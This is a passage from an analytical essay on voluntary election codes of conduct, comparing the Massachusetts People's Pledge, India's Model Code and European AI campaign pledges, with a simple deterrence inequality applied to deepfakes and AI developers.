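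### Getting parties to sign, and to comply

International IDEA stresses the importance of who writes a code. In the Netherlands in 2021, the interior ministry invited the parties to draft a code on online political advertising, and International IDEA mediated. Eleven of the 13 parties in parliament signed, as did Facebook, Google, Snapchat and TikTok. In France the same year, the governing party proposed its own pledges, and no joint agreement followed. In Germany, 22 civil society groups wrote a detailed code. The parties declined to sign it, but six parties issued a one-paragraph declaration instead.

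International IDEA's account covers only three countries and describes a process it ran itself. The 2024 German agreement still fits that account, since the parties wrote it themselves and six signed. However, most of the few AI posts the signatories then published lacked the required label. Drafting a code together seems to be a good way to get signatures, but International IDEA concedes that researchers have yet to compare what different kinds of pledge achieve.

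The other cases give more support to its advice to make commitments measurable. It points out that a spending cap is easier to check than a promise to keep targeted advertising within undefined ethical limits. Similarly, a requirement that a label cover a tenth of the screen is easier to check than a ban on deception.

In *Dialogues on Voluntary Codes of Conduct for Political Parties in Elections*, a guide for people who mediate such talks, Monney and Valladares Molleda (2017) write that authorities can impose sanctions only under a legally binding code, while a voluntary one relies on damage to reputation. India's Code fits neither category neatly because it is non-statutory but enforced.

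The guide also describes arrangements that fall between having a public enforcer and having no enforcer at all. In Tunisia in 2014, the signatories met every two weeks during the campaign to settle complaints. In Peru in 2016, they set up a Tribunal of Honour of respected figures acceptable to every party. After journalists alleged that a presidential candidate had plagiarised parts of his doctoral thesis, the tribunal heard him in private and then publicly declared him unsuitable for office. None of the European AI codes had a comparable body.

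### When keeping a promise pays

A party that cares only about its own advantage will keep a promise when

pS + qR ≥ G

G is what the party gains by breaking the promise. S is the harm the penalty does to the party, including bad publicity, and p is the chance that someone catches the party in time for the penalty to hurt. R is the harm rivals do if they retaliate, and q is the chance that the breach provokes retaliation.

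With the invented values G = 1, S = 2, q = 0.5 and R = 0.8, the threat of retaliation amounts to 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. If p is 0.2, the expected penalty is also 0.4. The total of 0.8 is less than the gain of 1, so the party breaks its promise. If p is 0.4, the expected penalty is 0.8 and the total is 1.2, so the party keeps its promise. The tipping point is p = 0.3. Even a penalty twice as large as the gain fails to deter the party when it expects to get away with it four times out of five.

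Proxy accounts mainly reduce p, because an enforcer who sees the video must also connect it to the party. If this cuts p from 0.4 to 0.1, the total drops to 0.6. If rivals can't tell who was responsible either, q may fall as well.

Late decisions also reduce p, because p counts only the penalties that arrive in time. If an enforcer eventually rules against 80 per cent of breaches but issues only a quarter of those rulings before the vote, p is 0.2 and the promise fails, even though the enforcer's annual figures would look good. The Commission's ruling on the Banswara speech also came too late.

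Distrust of the enforcer mainly lowers S. A censure hurts a party because voters take it as a sign that the party misbehaved. If the party's supporters think the enforcer is biased, they may ignore the censure or even rally around the party. If S falls by half to 1 and p stays at 0.4, the total returns to 0.8.

Distrust can also remove the threat of retaliation. If rivals expect the governing party to cheat with impunity, they may cheat whatever it does, so keeping the promise no longer restrains them and q is effectively zero. IANS reported that Gyanesh Kumar, the chief election commissioner, argued in July 2026 that record turnout in that year's state elections showed Indians' trust in their democratic institutions. High turnout may well show that voters think elections matter, but people also turn out in large numbers when they are angry, and the inequality depends at least as much on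 whether the losing parties think the Commission treats them fairly.

Nobody can put numbers on these terms for a real party, so the inequality is useful only for seeing whether a change makes a party more or less likely to keep its promise. It also leaves out politicians who keep promises because they think they should. When G is close to zero, as it may have been for Germany's Social Democrats, a party will keep nearly any promise not to misuse AI, even one with no penalty for breaking it.

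### The People's Pledge

After the Supreme Court's 2010 *Citizens United* ruling, American groups that were formally independent of candidates could spend unlimited sums on election advertising. By January 2012, such groups had already put millions of dollars into the Massachusetts Senate race. Brown, the Republican incumbent, and Warren, his Democratic challenger, could not legally stop them, so they agreed to fine themselves for the groups' advertising.

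*Warren and Brown sign agreement to fend off third party advertising* (2012), a post on the Massachusetts politics blog Blue Mass Group, reproduces the text of the agreement. If an outside group ran a broadcast, cable, satellite or online advertisement that supported a candidate or attacked the opponent, the candidate who benefited would pay half its cost to a charity of the opponent's choice. The candidate had to pay within three days of discovering who had bought the advertisement, what it cost and how long it would run. The candidates also wrote jointly to warn the outside groups that "your spending will damage the candidate you intend to help."

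Sitaraman (2014), in *Contracting Around Citizens United*, describes what happened next. He was Warren's policy director at the time, so he had a stake in the Pledge looking good. In early March a small group ran online advertisements for Brown, who asked it to stop and agreed to pay $327. Later that month the American Petroleum Institute ran advertisements praising Brown's position on oil taxes. Brown's campaign argued that the Pledge did not cover advertisements about issues, but agreed to pay almost $35,000 under pressure from Warren's campaign. No other outside group broke the Pledge before election day, and a political group linked to the Republican strategist Karl Rove kept its television advertisements out of the state.

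The fine was too small to explain this. Sitaraman gives the example of a candidate with $2 million to spend and an outside group that adds $1 million. The candidate pays $500,000 to charity and still has $2.5 million of supporting advertising, half a million more than without the group. In the inequality, p was close to 1 because everyone could see the advertisements, but with G set at 1 the fine contributed only 0.5, so something else had to supply the rest.

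The Pledge held partly because G was smaller than it looks. The law restricts coordination between outside groups and candidates, so a group's advertisement may clash with the campaign's plans, and a dollar spent on it is worth less than a dollar of the candidate's money. Reputation explains much of the rest. Brown was a Republican seeking votes in a Democratic state as an independent-minded moderate, and he ran a radio advertisement taking credit for the Pledge, so going back on it a few weeks later would have been very awkward. He could also expect groups on Warren's side to return if the pact collapsed.

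An earlier pact in the same state supports the idea that the fine still mattered. In 1996 Senate candidates John Kerry and William Weld agreed to cap their spending, with no penalty for going over. The deal collapsed weeks before the vote, with each accusing the other of cheating.

The best-known study of the Pledge's effect is by the American campaign group Common Cause (unrelated to the Indian case over government publicity), which wanted other candidates to copy the Pledge. *A Plea for A Pledge* reports that outside spending made up 9 per cent of the total in Massachusetts, against an average of 57 per cent in competitive Senate races in Virginia, Wisconsin and Ohio. About 36 per cent of television advertisements in Massachusetts were negative, compared with 84 per cent in the other three states.

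The gap is so large that the Pledge probably explains a good part of it. However, Brown and Warren raised so much themselves, in what was then the most expensive Senate race in history, that the outside groups' share would have been smaller anyway. The change within Massachusetts is better evidence. Outside groups were spending millions there before January 2012, and afterwards the known breaches on air and online were tiny.

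Some of the money went to campaigning that the Pledge did not cover, such as the recorded phone calls that Rove's allies paid for. Three Democrats running for governor of Rhode Island adopted a similar pledge in 2014. Crowther (2014), in *Rolling Back the Tide*, a report for the campaign group Public Citizen, found one breach, a $1,200 newspaper advertisement. But a group supporting one candidate spent $75,000 on direct mail, and a trade union spent $100,000 making a video that it posted on YouTube. The pledge did not count the video because the union had not paid to distribute it. Most of the party AI videos in India would have fallen outside the pledge for the same reason.

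### Could a campaign fine itself for deepfakes?

Unlike the AI codes, the Pledge fined the candidate who benefited from an advertisement, whoever had made it. Nobody had to prove a link between Brown and the Petroleum Institute, so a group could not help him by pretending to be independent. A similar rule for AI would fine a party for a proxy account's deepfake of its rival.

It would also reward anyone who wanted to frame that party. The Pledge's signatories foresaw this and promised to work together on "sham ads", which appear to support a candidate but are meant to cost them votes and money. *The People's Pledge Gimmick* (Wachob, 2015), a critique from a group that opposes limits on political speech, describes a trick of this sort from Arizona in 2008. A gay rights organisation sent a mass email "supporting" a socially conservative candidate to anger that candidate's own voters. Under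 the state's funding rules at the time, the email also brought the opponent extra public money.

In 2012 a group planning a sham advertisement had to buy airtime, often under a name that reporters could investigate. A deepfake costs almost nothing to make and post, so framing a rival is now inexpensive, and a fine set at half the cost of the post would also be almost nothing. A fixed fine per video would be large enough to matter, but it would also increase the incentive to frame a rival.

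The other difficulty is getting candidates to sign. As of July 2015, according to Wachob, the Brown-Warren race was the only congressional general election in which both candidates had agreed to such a pledge. Gabriel Gomez, the Republican in the next Massachusetts Senate race, refused in 2013, and The Christian Science Monitor's *Mass. Senate race* reported that outside money was paying for a blitz of negative advertisements. Common Cause complained that Brown himself would not discuss a pledge when he ran in New Hampshire in 2014.

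Ed Markey, who beat Gomez, is an example of how the calculation changes. He signed a pledge with fines in his 2013 primary. By 2020 he was the sitting senator, with an environmental group planning to spend $5 million on his re-election, and he rejected the version his challengers had signed. According to CommonWealth Beacon's *People's Pledge becomes flashpoint in Senate primary race*, he proposed one with no fine. All three campaigns would first have to agree that an advertisement was negative and would then condemn it at a joint press conference, which would have given the campaign that benefited a veto. Later in the race, a group linked to the family of his opponent, Joe Kennedy III, ran advertisements against Markey. According to New England Public Media (2020), Kennedy replied that the group existed only because Markey had refused to renew the pledge.

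Sitaraman expects agreements mainly in close races, where both candidates have enough money and neither can be sure whose outside supporters will spend more. Candidates lose interest once they know who has the advantage. India's parties were also unsure of their prospects in 1979.

### Where the Indian comparison breaks down

The Model Code's limits on governments have the best record of compliance of any part of the code, and they apply to acts that only office-holders can commit. When a minister misuses a state helicopter, there is a flight log, a pilot and usually a crowd where it lands, so the chance of detection is high before the Commission does anything. The Commission's November 2026 order on retired officials covers people whom a state government has hired and can therefore name.

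Anyone can make an AI video. In November 2026 a clip appeared to show Nitin Nabin, national president of the BJP, India's governing party, making damaging remarks about China, Pakistan and an Indian fighter aircraft. The party said someone had used AI to alter a speech he gave in Chandigarh. Prokerala's *Delhi Police lodge case over AI-generated video of BJP chief Nitin Nabin* (2026) reported that the police opened a case within two days. The BJP asked them, among other things, to identify the accounts spreading the clip. Unlike Congress when a BJP minister broke the Code, the BJP could not name the culprit.

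The Commission's three-hour rule leaves out such clips because it covers only "official party handles", as The Morung Express quoted it. Europe's parties made a broader commitment. According to The Brussels Times' *EU strengthens rules on campaigning ahead of 2024 elections*, they promised not to use intermediaries to place campaign messages without attribution. This is the right promise to ask for, but an outsider who suspects a breach has to find out who was behind an anonymous account, and the code made nobody responsible for investigating.

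Retaliation also works differently. A party harmed by a minister's misuse of office has to win power before it can do the same, whereas a party harmed by a deepfake can post its own that afternoon. The prospect of a quick reply did not deter the AAP or the BJP in the Delhi campaign of January 2025, though in principle it should deter better than the prospect of a distant one. Perhaps each party thought it was winning the exchange, or that the other would carry on regardless.

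The comparison is weakest for model developers. The Commission has power over parties because it controls things they need, such as the reserved symbol and the right to campaign. No election authority controls anything comparable that OpenAI or Google needs. The Indian and EU rules on synthetic media mostly concern labels, provenance data and certain kinds of unlawful content. No public body checks whether a developer applies its own election policy equally to both sides. In India, the body closest to that role is a ministry, which answers to the party in power.

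Developers also have little reason to police each other. A party suffers when a rival breaks a pledge, but OpenAI loses nothing obvious when another company's model produces a deepfake of a candidate, and it may lose a customer by refusing to make one itself. Only the penalty side of the inequality, pS, is left to deter a developer from breaking its pledge, and usually only that developer can detect the breach.

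In one respect, though, developers are easier to supervise than the people who post deepfakes. The big developers are few and well known, and they can keep records of customers' requests. An auditor with access to those records could count how often a model refused each party's campaign, much as an official could check Indian parties' AI logs against their posts. Such an audit would raise serious privacy objections, since the records would include campaigns' private drafts, and it would miss open-weight models.
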